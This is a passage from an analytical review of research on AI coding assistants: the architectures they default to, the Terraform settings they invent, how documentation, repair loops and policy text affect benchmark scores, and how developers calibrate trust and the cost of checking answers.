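| Prompt | Lines of code | Files | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | None |
| Return structured data and check its format | 472 | 4 | Format checker, retries, fallback answers |
| Act as an agent with three named tools | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, agent loop, SQLite database |

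Konrad and colleagues attribute the differences to prompt wording alone, but the prompts also ask for different features. A chatbot that can look up an account needs more code than one that reads from a list. The parts nobody requested, such as the SQLite database, show the agent's own choices most clearly. The researchers ran each prompt once and present the example as an illustration, so it cannot show how often an agent would add the same parts.

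*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received identical features, interface routes and data fields in both conditions, but only one prompt included a written architecture. Without it, the agent built a working system with a flat structure, in which request handlers shared one data store. The average overall score, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 5.08 without the architecture and 8.42 with it. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which included adherence to a design that one group had never seen. Code quality scores, which this affects less, still differed by 1.67 points. Each condition had only three trials.

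Evidence from real projects is less worrying. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found the number of architectural smells (structural warning signs) did not change after Java projects adopted agents. But counting smells would not detect a well-built design that does not suit the team, such as a Kafka pipeline in the web shop.

The largest test of how prompts affect structure is Sagenschneider's *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (October 2026), which measured the size of the effect that Konrad and colleagues had claimed. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to one web endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) in two versions of the same application. One version used Spring, a widely used Java framework, where the agent could add each new rule to an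 existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where each rule becomes a new function in a chain.

The agent worked under five conditions: the change request alone, a general request for well-structured code, an automatic quality check, the formula for a structural score, and a review by a second AI agent. Ten runs of each combination produced 6,000 implementations.

The total complexity of the finished code varied by only 7% to 20% across all ten combinations, depending on the measure. Its location varied much more. For each measure, Sagenschneider calculated a spread,

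S = (highest average − lowest average) / mean of the averages,

over the four conditions without a reviewer. One measure was the share of changes that fell in a single file. In Spring, it was 34% with the request alone and 12% with the formula. The spread across the four conditions was 110% for Spring and 11% for OfficeFloor, a ratio of 10. Over eleven such measures the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 10.0, and for ten of them the 95% interval lay entirely above 1. How far a prompt changes the structure therefore depends heavily on the architecture that the agent starts with. The AI reviewer was the only condition that clearly moved OfficeFloor, where it raised the same share from 11% to 15%.

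Spreading code more evenly did not make it better in this test. Near the end of the Spring runs, every test passed at 27% of checkpoints with the request alone, but at only 3% with the formula. The agent almost always implemented the newest rule correctly but broke earlier ones. Averaged over the five conditions, the more concentrated Spring code was also slightly easier for a fresh agent to understand, and cheaper and faster to change.

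The experiment covers one application and one model, and Sagenschneider created and maintains OfficeFloor. The OfficeFloor project also included a guide with instructions to write small functions, while the Spring guide required only ordinary conventions. Some of OfficeFloor's stability may come from that guide. Sagenschneider considered it necessary because models have trained on much more Spring code than OfficeFloor code, and without the guide the agent fell back on Spring patterns. This is similar to defaulting to Flask or Python, but at the level of architecture. The paper does not count how often it happened.

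## Invented settings in Terraform code, and the effect of documentation and policy text

A default choice is hard to mark as wrong because the familiar option may suit the project. Invented details are easier to count if a complete list of the real ones exists, as it does for Terraform. Terraform is an infrastructure-as-code tool. Developers declare in text files the cloud resources they want, and Terraform creates them through a plug-in for each cloud provider. Every plug-in has a provider schema, a published list of the resource types it accepts and the settings of each type.

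In this example, the web shop's team asks for a RabbitMQ broker hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS) and receives a definition that includes these lines:

```
resource "aws_mq_broker" "shop" {
  broker_name       = "shop-messages"
  engine_type       = "RabbitMQ"
  message_retention = "7 days"
}
```

The first two settings are real. The third looks just as natural, but the schema has no such setting for a broker, so Terraform rejects the file without anyone having to judge whether the answer was reasonable.

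Experiments on Terraform can therefore count hallucinations cleanly, but they test coding rather than design, because the requests mostly state what to build and the model has to declare it correctly. Provider documentation is not local context, because it is public and the same for every customer, though an organisation's own policies are closer to local context.

### Three gates and one benchmark

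Researchers can put each generated file through three tests. The first is the command `terraform validate`. According to *terraform validate command*, a documentation page from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, it checks syntax, internal consistency, setting names and value types without contacting the cloud provider. The invented setting `message_retention` would fail this test.

The second gate, `terraform plan`, works out what Terraform would create. A file can fail here if, for example, a variable has no value or the code refers to a missing file.

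At the third gate, a program called Open Policy Agent compares the planned resources with a policy, which is a set of rules written as code. A company might use a policy to require encryption for all stored data. In a benchmark, the policy represents the requirements in the request, so this gate tests whether valid code also meets those requirements.

An unwanted Kafka cluster could still pass the first two gates because `aws_msk_cluster`, Amazon's hosted Kafka, is a real resource type. The team would catch it automatically only if someone had turned ADR 7 into a policy that forbids new brokers. Passing the gates also doesn't guarantee a working system. Qiu, Kon and colleagues point out in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* that correct-looking code can still violate the cloud's requirements and fail at deployment.

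*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark used in the two main experiments on Terraform. It has 458 requests for AWS infrastructure, each with a reference solution and a policy. GPT-4 solved 19.4% of them at the first attempt. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) contrasts this with GPT-4's 86.6% on a test of short Python programs.

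Some of the difficulty came from the benchmark. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) found that only 59% of the reference solutions passed `terraform plan`. They also corrected 117 of the 458 policies because these contained errors or rejected legitimate solutions. Jouini later produced IaC-Eval v2, with 186 tasks, a newer AWS plug-in and updated policies. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable.

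### What GPT-4o invented

Nekrasov and colleagues first gave the 458 requests to GPT-4o without any documentation. They combined the first two gates into one technical check, which 288 answers (62.9%) failed. Another 46 passed it but did not meet the request, and 124 succeeded. The 288 failed answers contained 774 errors, most of them of five kinds:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Uses a setting that the schema does not allow | 326 |
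| Leaves out a required setting | 140 |
| Uses a block (a group of settings) that the schema does not allow | 104 |
| Leaves out a required block | 64 |
| Uses a resource type that does not exist | 44 |

Only 12 of the 774 errors involved Terraform's syntax or formatting. GPT-4o had learned the general form of the language but not the exact contents of the schema. Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination would predict this, because syntax follows regular patterns while the name of a rarely used setting is close to arbitrary.

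A rejected setting might have existed when the model was trained, so the researchers searched the AWS plug-in's change history from 2017 to April 2025. They found deprecation records for 17 of the 326 rejected settings, 2 of the 104 blocks and none of the 44 resource types. They classified the rest, 96% of all rejected items, as hallucinations.

That share is probably somewhat too high. The search counted an item as outdated only if its entry contained the word "deprecated". Terraform's message that a setting "is not expected here" can also refer to a real setting in the wrong place, which is still an error but not an invention. Jouini's experiment produced a rule against one such mistake, putting a Kafka cluster's monitoring settings in the block that describes its servers.

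Nekrasov and colleagues suggest a likely source for the invented names, though they did not test it. Public Terraform code often wraps resources in modules, which are reusable packages with settings chosen by their developers. If a model's training data included a module with a `message_retention` setting, the model could output that name as if it were part of the AWS schema, rather than a setting defined by another team.

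The code that passed the technical check but did not meet the request had different faults. Of 42 such errors, 14 involved the wrong type of resource, 12 a missing resource, 10 an outdated resource and 6 a wrong configuration. One request was for a "serverless" Kafka cluster, but GPT-4o declared an ordinary one. The researchers suggest that it defaulted to the more common type, which would resemble the choice of Python for the trading platform. However, the request also specified three broker nodes, which may have led the model to choose an ordinary cluster.

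### Plain retrieval and graph retrieval

The researchers then repeated the test with AWS documentation. Their plain retrieval system divided the documentation into passages of up to 1,500 characters and gave the model the five passages most similar to each request. These passages can omit needed information. For example, a search for a RabbitMQ broker might return a passage on its logs but not the list of required settings.

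Graph retrieval began with the same search but used the results only to identify relevant resource types. It then looked up each type in a graph that linked types to their settings, blocks and examples. For the broker, it would return every required setting, the names of the optional ones and a short example, even if the search had found only the passage about logs.

Three further versions changed what the graph supplied. The first selected the optional settings and examples closest to the request. The second did the same using descriptions that a language model had rewritten in plainer terms. The third also added resources that the selected ones refer to, such as the network a broker runs in.

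| Documentation supplied | Passed the technical check | Met the request, among those that passed | Overall success | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 175 |
| Plain retrieval | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% | 1,432 |
| Graph retrieval | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% | 1,462 |
| Graph, matched optional settings | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% | 2,319 |
| Graph, rewritten descriptions | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% | 2,418 |
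| Graph, referenced resources | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% | 3,517 |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The comparison covers 457 of the requests.)

The paper's abstract attributes 62.6% overall success and 75.3% technical success to the added documentation. Both figures come from the version with rewritten descriptions, but the second is mislabelled. That version's technical success was 83.2%, and 75.3% of its valid answers met the request. Overall success is the product of these two rates (0.832 × 0.753 = 0.626), so the mislabelling doesn't affect it. The introduction gives overall success as 60.4%, which is the result for the version with referenced resources. A later passage gives technical success rates of 90.3% and 93.4%, which match none of the paper's tables.

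Plain retrieval produced the largest gain in the table, from 27.1% to 52.5%. Factual errors, mostly invented names, fell from 502 without documentation to 136 with plain retrieval and 61 with the basic graph. The differences among the four graph versions were too small to be statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Adding every referenced resource helped with some complicated requests but cluttered simple ones, and it more than doubled the prompt's length.

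The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because it covered documentation for only the 199 resource types that the benchmark uses. The AWS plug-in has more than 1,000, so a team searching its full documentation could mistake many more similar passages for the right one.

### The "correctness-congruence gap"

Documentation more than doubled the share of valid code, but the share of valid code that met the request stayed between about 73% and 75%. Nekrasov and colleagues call this difference the "correctness-congruence gap". Code is correct if it obeys the schema, a fixed and published list, and congruent if it serves the user's purpose, including goals and constraints the user never stated. The researchers conclude that a model with good documentation can be a capable "coder" but remains a poor "architect".

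The number of answers that passed the technical check but did the wrong thing rose from 46 without documentation to 94 with rewritten descriptions. The system also produced far more good answers, but a team would have to find twice as many wrong ones without an error message to help.

The steady percentage could hide an effect of documentation on congruence. Better documentation lets more of the difficult requests reach the final test, so the set of answers tested there changes. To allow for this, the researchers compared only requests for which GPT-4o wrote valid code under both conditions. Among the 134 that passed both without documentation and with plain retrieval, the code met the request significantly more often with plain retrieval. Graph retrieval showed no clear gain in the equivalent comparison. Plain retrieval may have helped because the passages it found sometimes included worked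 examples close to what the user wanted.

The benchmark also can't justify the word "architect", because most of its policies test whether the code contains particular resources and settings, not whether a serverless Kafka cluster was a sensible choice for the person who asked.

### Fetching documents once or searching while writing

Jouini's experiment recorded failures at each of the three gates separately. It covered GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model that can run on a local machine. Each file counts only at the first gate it failed:

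| Model and help | Failed validate | Failed plan | Failed policy | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no documents | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 (14.0%) |
| Qwen 7B, documents fetched once | 98 | 15 | 12 | 61 (32.8%) |
| Qwen 7B, searching while it works | 66 | 14 | 21 | 85 (45.7%) |
| GPT-4o, no documents | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 (41.4%) |
| GPT-4o, searching while it works | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 (70.4%) |
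| GPT-4o, search and repair | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 (84.4%) |
| GPT-4o, search, repair and policy text | 1 | 9 | 3 | 173 (93.0%) |
| GPT-5.4, no documents | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 (62.4%) |

A program that fetches documents only once has to select everything the model will need in advance. An agent that searches while it works can find partway through that a broker needs a network, then look up the network's settings too. Qwen solved 43 tasks only when it searched for itself and 19 others only when the program fetched the documents in advance. The timing of the search may not explain all of that difference, because the version that fetched documents once also divided the work into three fixed steps.

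Good documentation made up for much of the difference in ability between models. Qwen with search scored about as well as GPT-4o without it, and GPT-4o with search scored somewhat higher than GPT-5.4 without it, although the margins of error overlap. Jouini did not test GPT-5.4 with search, so the experiment can't show how much a stronger model still gains from documentation.

The figures also cast doubt on how general the correctness-congruence gap is. Without documents, 95 of GPT-4o's answers reached the policy gate and 77 of them passed (81%). With search, 140 reached it and 131 passed (94%). GPT-4o's pass rate at the final gate rose in this experiment but not in the earlier one. The difference could come from the agent's ability to run several searches, or from the smaller, corrected set of tasks.

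### Why an error message is not enough

Repair means returning the checker's errors to the model and letting it try again, up to three times in Jouini's experiment. It raised the pass rate of GPT-4o with search from 70.4% to 84.4%, and that of Qwen from 45.7% to 62.9%. Most of GPT-4o's successes came on the first or second attempt. About 16% of its tasks failed every attempt.

Invented settings were especially persistent in the smaller model, Qwen, where they still accounted for 27 of 69 failures after repair. Terraform's message identifies the setting it rejects but doesn't give the name of the right one. If `message_retention` has no real equivalent, the model can delete the line. But if the broker needs a setting that the model has misnamed, the message rules out only one possibility. With 20 equally plausible names and four attempts, a model that never repeated a guess would have a 20%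 chance of finding the right one. A page of documentation would give it the name.

Other studies have found similar limits. *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) found that each round of error feedback helped less than the one before, until further rounds made no difference. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) reports that gains level off at about five rounds, and that the same pattern appears when models repair existing code.

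Fixing deployment errors can also produce a system that works but isn't what the user wanted. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 153 tasks in CloudFormation, Amazon's language for declaring infrastructure. Between 20.8% and 30.2% of first attempts deployed successfully on AWS. With up to 25 rounds of error feedback and some human feedback, every model's success rate passed 90%. But agreement with the user's intent was only 25.2%, according to the abstract. Deployment errors can show that a broker has no network, but they don't show whether it is the broker the shop wanted.

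Jouini also used GPT-5.4 to turn Qwen's past errors into written rules, expanding a short instruction into more than 40 lines of advice, such as the exact spelling of a value or the length of a password. This raised the score of Qwen with search from 45.7% to 53.2%. The gain may be smaller on new tasks, because the 124 tasks used to develop the rules appear to be among the 186 used to test them.

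A stricter approach prevents the model from writing an invalid name. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes a system that limits the model's output to Terraform's grammar and the settings in the provider's schema. Under that restriction, a model could not write `message_retention`. It could still choose a setting or resource type that exists but is wrong.

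### What the policy text added

After search and repair, 14 of GPT-4o's answers failed at the policy gate, up from 9 before repair, because more answers passed the earlier gates and this exposed more policy failures. Jouini then put the full text of the relevant policy into each prompt, and policy failures fell to 3. Jouini concludes that 11 of the 14 policy failures (79%) were "information gaps", meaning that the model could do the task but lacked a necessary fact.

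The conclusion is fair for those 11 tasks, but the missing facts were mostly trivial. The policies checked the label the code gave a resource. For instance, a policy could require a storage bucket to be labeled "example" even though the request never mentioned that label. GPT-4o wrote working code but failed because it chose a different label, and it could not have known the required one from the request.

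Jouini traced the other three failures to faults in the benchmark. Two policies contradicted themselves, and one checked for a value in the wrong place. So none of the 14 failures is good evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood how to build the infrastructure. They are equally weak evidence about real company policies, which are more likely to concern encryption, permitted regions or who may access data.

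The supplied text was also the rule used to grade the answers. It seems to have helped with more than labels. Six answers that had failed at the first gate also passed once GPT-4o saw the policy, possibly because the policy named the resources and settings that a correct answer needed. One task that had passed now failed. Jouini describes the test as a diagnosis and warns against comparing its 93.0% with the scores of systems that did not see the policy.

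Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran a harder test of policy text in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*. They gave seven models 17 requests for AWS infrastructure with three levels of security guidance: none, general advice, and a list of specific rules with the settings each rule requires. Two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, then checked the valid code against their published security rules. The most detailed prompts again included rules used for grading, but the models had to do more than copy a label to follow them.

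Claude Opus 4 improved greatly with guidance. (The recorded model identifier is `claude-opus-4-5`, so this was probably Opus 4.5.) The number of its answers that passed Trivy rose from 4 with no guidance to 105 with general advice and 124 of 134 with specific rules. Its passes under Checkov, which is stricter, rose from 0 to 4 and then to 31 of 134. GPT-5.4 did much worse. Its Trivy passes rose from 2 to 51 with general advice but fell to 24 of 146 with specific rules, because it added encrypted logging with dependencies that the scanner could not resolve. It passed Checkov only twice.

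A model can be given the text of a rule and still fail to follow it. Correcting a label takes one word, while adding encryption or logging may require several new resources that work together. A failed scan doesn't always mean a bad design. Two of the most common Checkov failures were missing event notifications and missing copies of stored data in a second region. A small web shop might reasonably decide that it needs neither, but a scanner that applies the same rules to every project can't take that into account.

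### Results from newer models

The 27.1% and 14.0% baselines are poor guides to how often a current assistant invents a setting, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder are old models. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 and Anthropic to Claude Fable 5.1 by October 2026. The same review notes that researchers tested most techniques for improving generated code on models that have since been replaced.

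GPT-5.4 is closer to current models, and two studies produced nearly the same estimate for it. Without documentation, 84.9% of its answers passed `terraform validate` in Jouini's experiment, and 85.3% passed in the May 2026 tests by Vargas and colleagues. GPT-4o's pass rate on Jouini's tasks was 59.1%.

The typical errors have changed too. Vargas and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 mostly failed by referring to resources that their own code never declared. For example, a broker definition might place the broker in a network that appears nowhere in the file. This happened mainly in complicated requests that combined networks with encryption. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often used settings that AWS had since moved or removed. By contrast, Nekrasov and colleagues could trace few of GPT-4o's errors to outdated knowledge. Up-to-date documentation should help with outdated settings, but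 an undeclared network is an inconsistency within the model's own answer.

Extra context sometimes introduced new errors. When Vargas and colleagues added one secure example to the prompt, the number of GPT-5.4 answers that passed `terraform plan` fell from 185 to 133 of 255. The example used variables whose values would normally come from another file. The models copied this structure without supplying the values, so `terraform plan` stopped. In a real project, those values might well have existed elsewhere.

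Most Terraform benchmarks require models to write a complete file from scratch, but developers usually change existing infrastructure. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2025) tests such changes with 100 edits to projects that use the AWS Cloud Development Kit, a tool for defining infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. Each model received the whole project, about ten files on average, and its edit had to pass a set of tests. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 34% of the edits right on its first attempt. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

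Even with the project's code, the models made errors about AWS itself. Depending on the model, 40% to 85% of the failures were syntax errors, most often incorrect use of a component's properties. A second attempt with detailed test results raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 64%. Tarasova and colleagues warn that this result may be too optimistic, because the test output often contained the exact value that the test expected. Such output can give the model the answer, which Terraform's rejection of an unknown setting does not.

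Documentation had mixed effects on those second attempts. With detailed errors, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2's score from 56% to 65% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 48% to 26%. With only brief errors, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 40% to 46%. This suggests GPT-4.1 could use the documents on their own but struggled when a long list of errors came with them.

Newer agents do well at repairing live infrastructure, which is a different skill from writing definitions. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent on 12 operational tasks, such as recovering a crashed service or correcting a faulty configuration. The strongest combination had an average score of 89.2% and completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Across all 18, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last (for example,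 through a restart), but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The agents could not see the grading rules, so some of these failures may come from expectations the task never stated, as with the hidden labels in IaC-Eval v2.

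## How generic and invented answers change trust

Terraform rejects invented settings before they do harm, so a developer can use a model that invents them without trusting it much. Design advice rarely has such a check. If an assistant proposes Kafka or refers to a "notification-service", the web shop's team has to decide for itself how much to trust the answer.

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on the assistant. Reliance is what the person does, such as adopting a proposal unchecked. Calibration is how well trust matches accuracy. If an assistant names the right service 70% of the time, a developer who expects 95% overtrusts it and one who expects 40% undertrusts it. A developer who correctly expects 70% still can't tell which answers are wrong. Someone with very little trust may still rely on an assistant all day if its answers are easy to check, so a survey about trust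 doesn't measure how people use the assistant.

### Complaints from 65 practitioners

Alongside their analysis of ChatGPT conversations, Wang and colleagues ran a survey specifically about design. In June 2025 they emailed people they had found through GitHub and LinkedIn, 1,130 in all counting a pilot, and received 65 valid responses (5.8%). Participants described the limitations of language models in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into six categories:

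| Limitation | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Lengthy outputs | 32 (49%) |
| Code generated from a design does not run | 28 (43%) |
| Unclear requirements lead to unsuitable designs | 11 to 28 |
| Hallucinated results | 11 to 28 |
| Difficulty uploading source files | 11 (17%) |
| Dependence on context | 8 (12%) |

The two ranges follow from the paper's totals. Participants made 118 mentions, which leaves 39 for unclear requirements and hallucinated results combined. Both problems ranked between code that doesn't run and file uploads.

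More people complained about length than about hallucination. The two complaints are connected because a long answer takes longer to check and makes invented details easier to miss. One participant found hallucinations easy to encounter "when there is a lot of content".

Wang and colleagues have no separate category for generic output. Their closest category is dependence on context, which includes one participant's warning that missing information can make the output "completely unusable". They may also have counted some generic answers as hallucinated results, since they describe those as making a design irrelevant to its requirements.

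The survey questions were about limitations and benefits, not trust, and someone who complained about the tool may still rely on it. The participant who wrote that hallucinations make language models less practical also praised them for finding things the participant had overlooked. Of the 65 participants, 22 (34%) valued the early detection of design flaws.

### What the Stack Overflow surveys measured

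Much larger samples exist for AI tools in general. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its questions cover all AI use at work, so the answers say little about design assistants in particular. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 respondents, of whom 14,304 answered the question on trust:

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
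|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or they do not use AI | 0.5% |

A year earlier, in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. The 2025 and 2026 surveys can't show how much trust changed, because they asked different questions. The 2025 answers ranged from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", while most of the 2026 answers came with a condition. On its 2026 results page, Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31%. But a developer who believes nothing without checking it could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025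 and still count towards the 87% in 2026.

Nearly half of the respondents linked their trust to how easily they could verify an answer, and few extended it to important decisions, which would include most architecture decisions. Citing sources in AI answers was very important to 52% and at least somewhat important to 93%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that the most widely trusted context was a project's goals and requirements (85%), followed by code and documentation (73%).

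The most common frustration in the 2025 survey, at 66%, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. An almost-right answer takes longer to discard than an obviously wrong one because the reader has to check it closely.

### What checking costs

A simple calculation shows how each failure makes an assistant less useful. The average gain from an answer is

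G = S − C − m · L

where S is the time the answer saves, C is the time spent checking it, m is the chance that it contains an error the check misses, and L is the time a missed error costs later. If a share e of answers contain an error and the check finds a share d of those errors, then m = e(1 − d).

Suppose that the web shop's assistant saves 30 minutes per answer, but one answer in ten refers to a service that doesn't exist. Each invented service that the team misses costs it 10 hours. A developer can check an answer in 12 minutes and finds 90% of the errors. Leaving out the time needed to correct errors that the check finds, the averages in minutes per answer are:

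| Situation | Time saved | Checking | Missed errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer checks nothing | 30 | 0 | 60 | −30 |
| The developer checks every answer | 30 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| A program flags every invented service | 30 | 1.2 | 0 | 28.8 |
| Half the answers are generic, and the developer checks every answer | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Ten answers in every 100 are wrong, but the developer doesn't know which ten. Checking all 100 takes 20 hours, and 18 of those hours are spent on answers that were right. If a program flagged the invented names, the developer would need to check only those ten. Without such a program, the developer has the same problem as the Microsoft developer who couldn't tell whether an unexplained suggestion was a hallucination.

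Generic output reduces the time saved. In the last row, half the answers are generic and save only 10 minutes each because the team has to rework them. That removes most of the gain, even though the assistant invents no more than before. A generic answer that the team doesn't recognise as generic does more damage because it becomes a missed error. For example, running a second message broker for years could take much more than 10 hours.

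Greater accuracy doesn't remove the need for checking until errors become rare. Checking every answer is worthwhile when

e > C/(d · L),

which is about 2.2% in this example. If the assistant improved and invented a service in only 3% of its answers, the developer should still check all of them. For a decision where a missed error would cost 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. A developer can therefore reasonably accept small suggestions unchecked and refuse to do so for important decisions, even if the assistant is equally accurate on both.

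Checking can also take longer than the work it replaces. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, partly because of the time spent verifying and integrating the output. That trial was about programming, and current tools are much stronger.

The 376 design tasks in the ChatGPT conversations give a rough idea of how much work a usable answer takes. Architecture tasks had a median of 11 rounds, and none ended after one. Tasks about design patterns, which have names and good public documentation, had a median of two rounds, and 48% took one. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the answer depends on the project. The number of rounds doesn't measure success, though, and some developers may have kept going because the conversation was useful.

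### Why design errors surface late

A missed error usually does more harm the longer it stays hidden. A call to the invented "notification-service" fails the first time someone runs it, but a Kafka pipeline can pass every test and work well on its first day. The problems appear months later, when two developers have to upgrade and monitor a second broker that other parts of the shop now depend on.

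Trust is harder to calibrate for architecture advice than for code because feedback on an architecture comes rarely and late. If code doesn't run, a developer finds out within seconds that the model was wrong. By the time feedback on an architecture arrives, it may be unclear whether the original advice was bad or the business changed.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April of that year. The participants worked in fields such as telecommunications, defence and banking, and discussed software engineering with AI in general. One, who leads development at a company that makes airline crew-planning software, described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which a tool is usually right but remains untrustworthy because nobody knows which outputs are wrong.

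His answer was to keep measuring outcomes. He found AI most valuable for real-time recovery, where the results of a decision appear within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where they take weeks. Bosch and colleagues conclude that trust based on outcomes works poorly when feedback is weak or slow. If so, it would also work poorly in architecture, where the results of a design decision can take longer to appear than those of a monthly plan.

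### How architects decide what to check

Some practitioners rely on AI without trusting it. One, at a firm that modernises old enterprise software, told Bosch and colleagues, "I don't trust AI at all". He compared it to a "genius junior engineer" and wanted people and quality gates to check its work. A telecommunications architect wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write the safeguards, because developers who write their own tests tend to test what they built rather than what they should have built. Using separate systems would help less when both share the same default.

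In the July 2026 focus group on architecture, participants told van Heesch and colleagues that they treat AI like a junior colleague or a subcontractor. They agreed that trust should depend on how critical a decision is, which they defined as how uncertain it is combined with how hard it would be to change. One participant would accept things they didn't fully understand if they could estimate the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could spread. Another became more scared the closer the work came to a production database with 10 million users. This matches the calculation above, in which more harmful errors are worth checking for even when they are rarer.

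The group also thought that existing tests and code analysis tools should remain the main safeguard, applied with "the same level of distrust" to code from people and AI. These tools are good at catching a call to a missing service, but not at catching a design that works but doesn't suit the team. The group's views may not represent those of working architects, because 12 of the 18 participants who returned a questionnaire were academics.

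Interviews and discussions show what people say they do, whereas Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) watched 18 pairs of software professionals at work for *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*. Each pair had up to 90 minutes to design a bicycle-parking app for a university campus and could use GPT-3.5 Turbo as much or as little as they liked. Two pairs didn't use it at all. Others used it to look things up or generate parts of the design, and one pair had it produce the entire design before settling on a single shared chat.

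All the pairs had the same task and the same model, so the model's general accuracy can't explain why some relied on it much more than others. The professionals examined the answers critically, which often gave them new insights into the design. But sometimes they settled on an early answer and stopped exploring alternatives.

The sessions took place in 2023 and early 2024, with a model that is now very old. Only three of the 36 participants had used a language model for software design at work. The app was a new project with no past decisions or existing services, so a familiar pattern may have suited it well. The experiment therefore can't show how designers react when an assistant overlooks local context.

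### Experience and overtrust

In Wang and colleagues' survey, all eight people who mentioned dependence on context had more than five years of experience. People with that much experience also made 9 of the 11 complaints about uploading source files. One explanation is that novices don't notice when a design ignores the project, and so trust it too much.

The numbers are too small to establish this. Of the 65 participants, 29 had more than five years of experience and 19 had less than three. A random draw of eight participants would include none of those 19 about 5% of the time. That is suggestive, but someone could have found many other patterns in the same data. Novices may also have noticed the problem without writing it down, or worked on small projects with little context for the assistant to miss. Wang and colleagues warn against generalising from these groups.

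Participants' estimates of how long they usually talk to a model are equally ambiguous. Twelve of the 29 most experienced said a design problem typically takes more than ten rounds, compared with one of the 19 least experienced. This might mean that novices accept answers too early. But six of the most experienced said they usually need only one round, so experience doesn't always lead to longer questioning.

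The 2025 Stack Overflow survey included 2,781 answers on trust from people learning to code and 12,908 from developers with at least ten years of experience. Among the learners, 6.1% highly trusted the accuracy of AI tools, compared with 2.5% of the experienced developers. The learners were also about twice as likely to say that the tools handle complex tasks very well (7.9% against 3.6%). Distrust of the tools' accuracy was almost as common among learners (44%) as among experienced developers (47%). Strong trust was rare even among learners, and it can be justified, because a model may well be more accurate on a beginner's exercises than on a large company's systems.

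By contrast, Van Heesch and colleagues cite a survey by Liang and colleagues in which developers' trust in AI code suggestions rose with experience.

The calculation shows why novices could be at greater risk even if they are just as suspicious. Suppose a novice at the web shop also spends 12 minutes checking each answer but finds only 20% of the invented services. The novice loses an average of 30 minutes per answer, the same as someone who doesn't check at all. The novice may not realise this for some time, because the time saved is immediate and the missed errors cause trouble later.

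Experienced people can overtrust an assistant through habit. Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, as many do with cookie banners. They see this as one cause of "cognitive debt", in which people gradually lose their understanding of their own system. An architect who has lost track of how the shop sends messages would be less likely to notice when a new proposal conflicts with it. This account is the researchers' interpretation of the discussion, and they didn't measure how often it happens.

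### Rising use and low trust

Use of AI tools has kept rising, though it should have stalled if errors lowered trust and low trust made people stop using AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of survey respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports 83% for 2026, though the wording of the question changed that year. Our World in Data, which publishes the same series, notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so its respondents may not represent developers worldwide.

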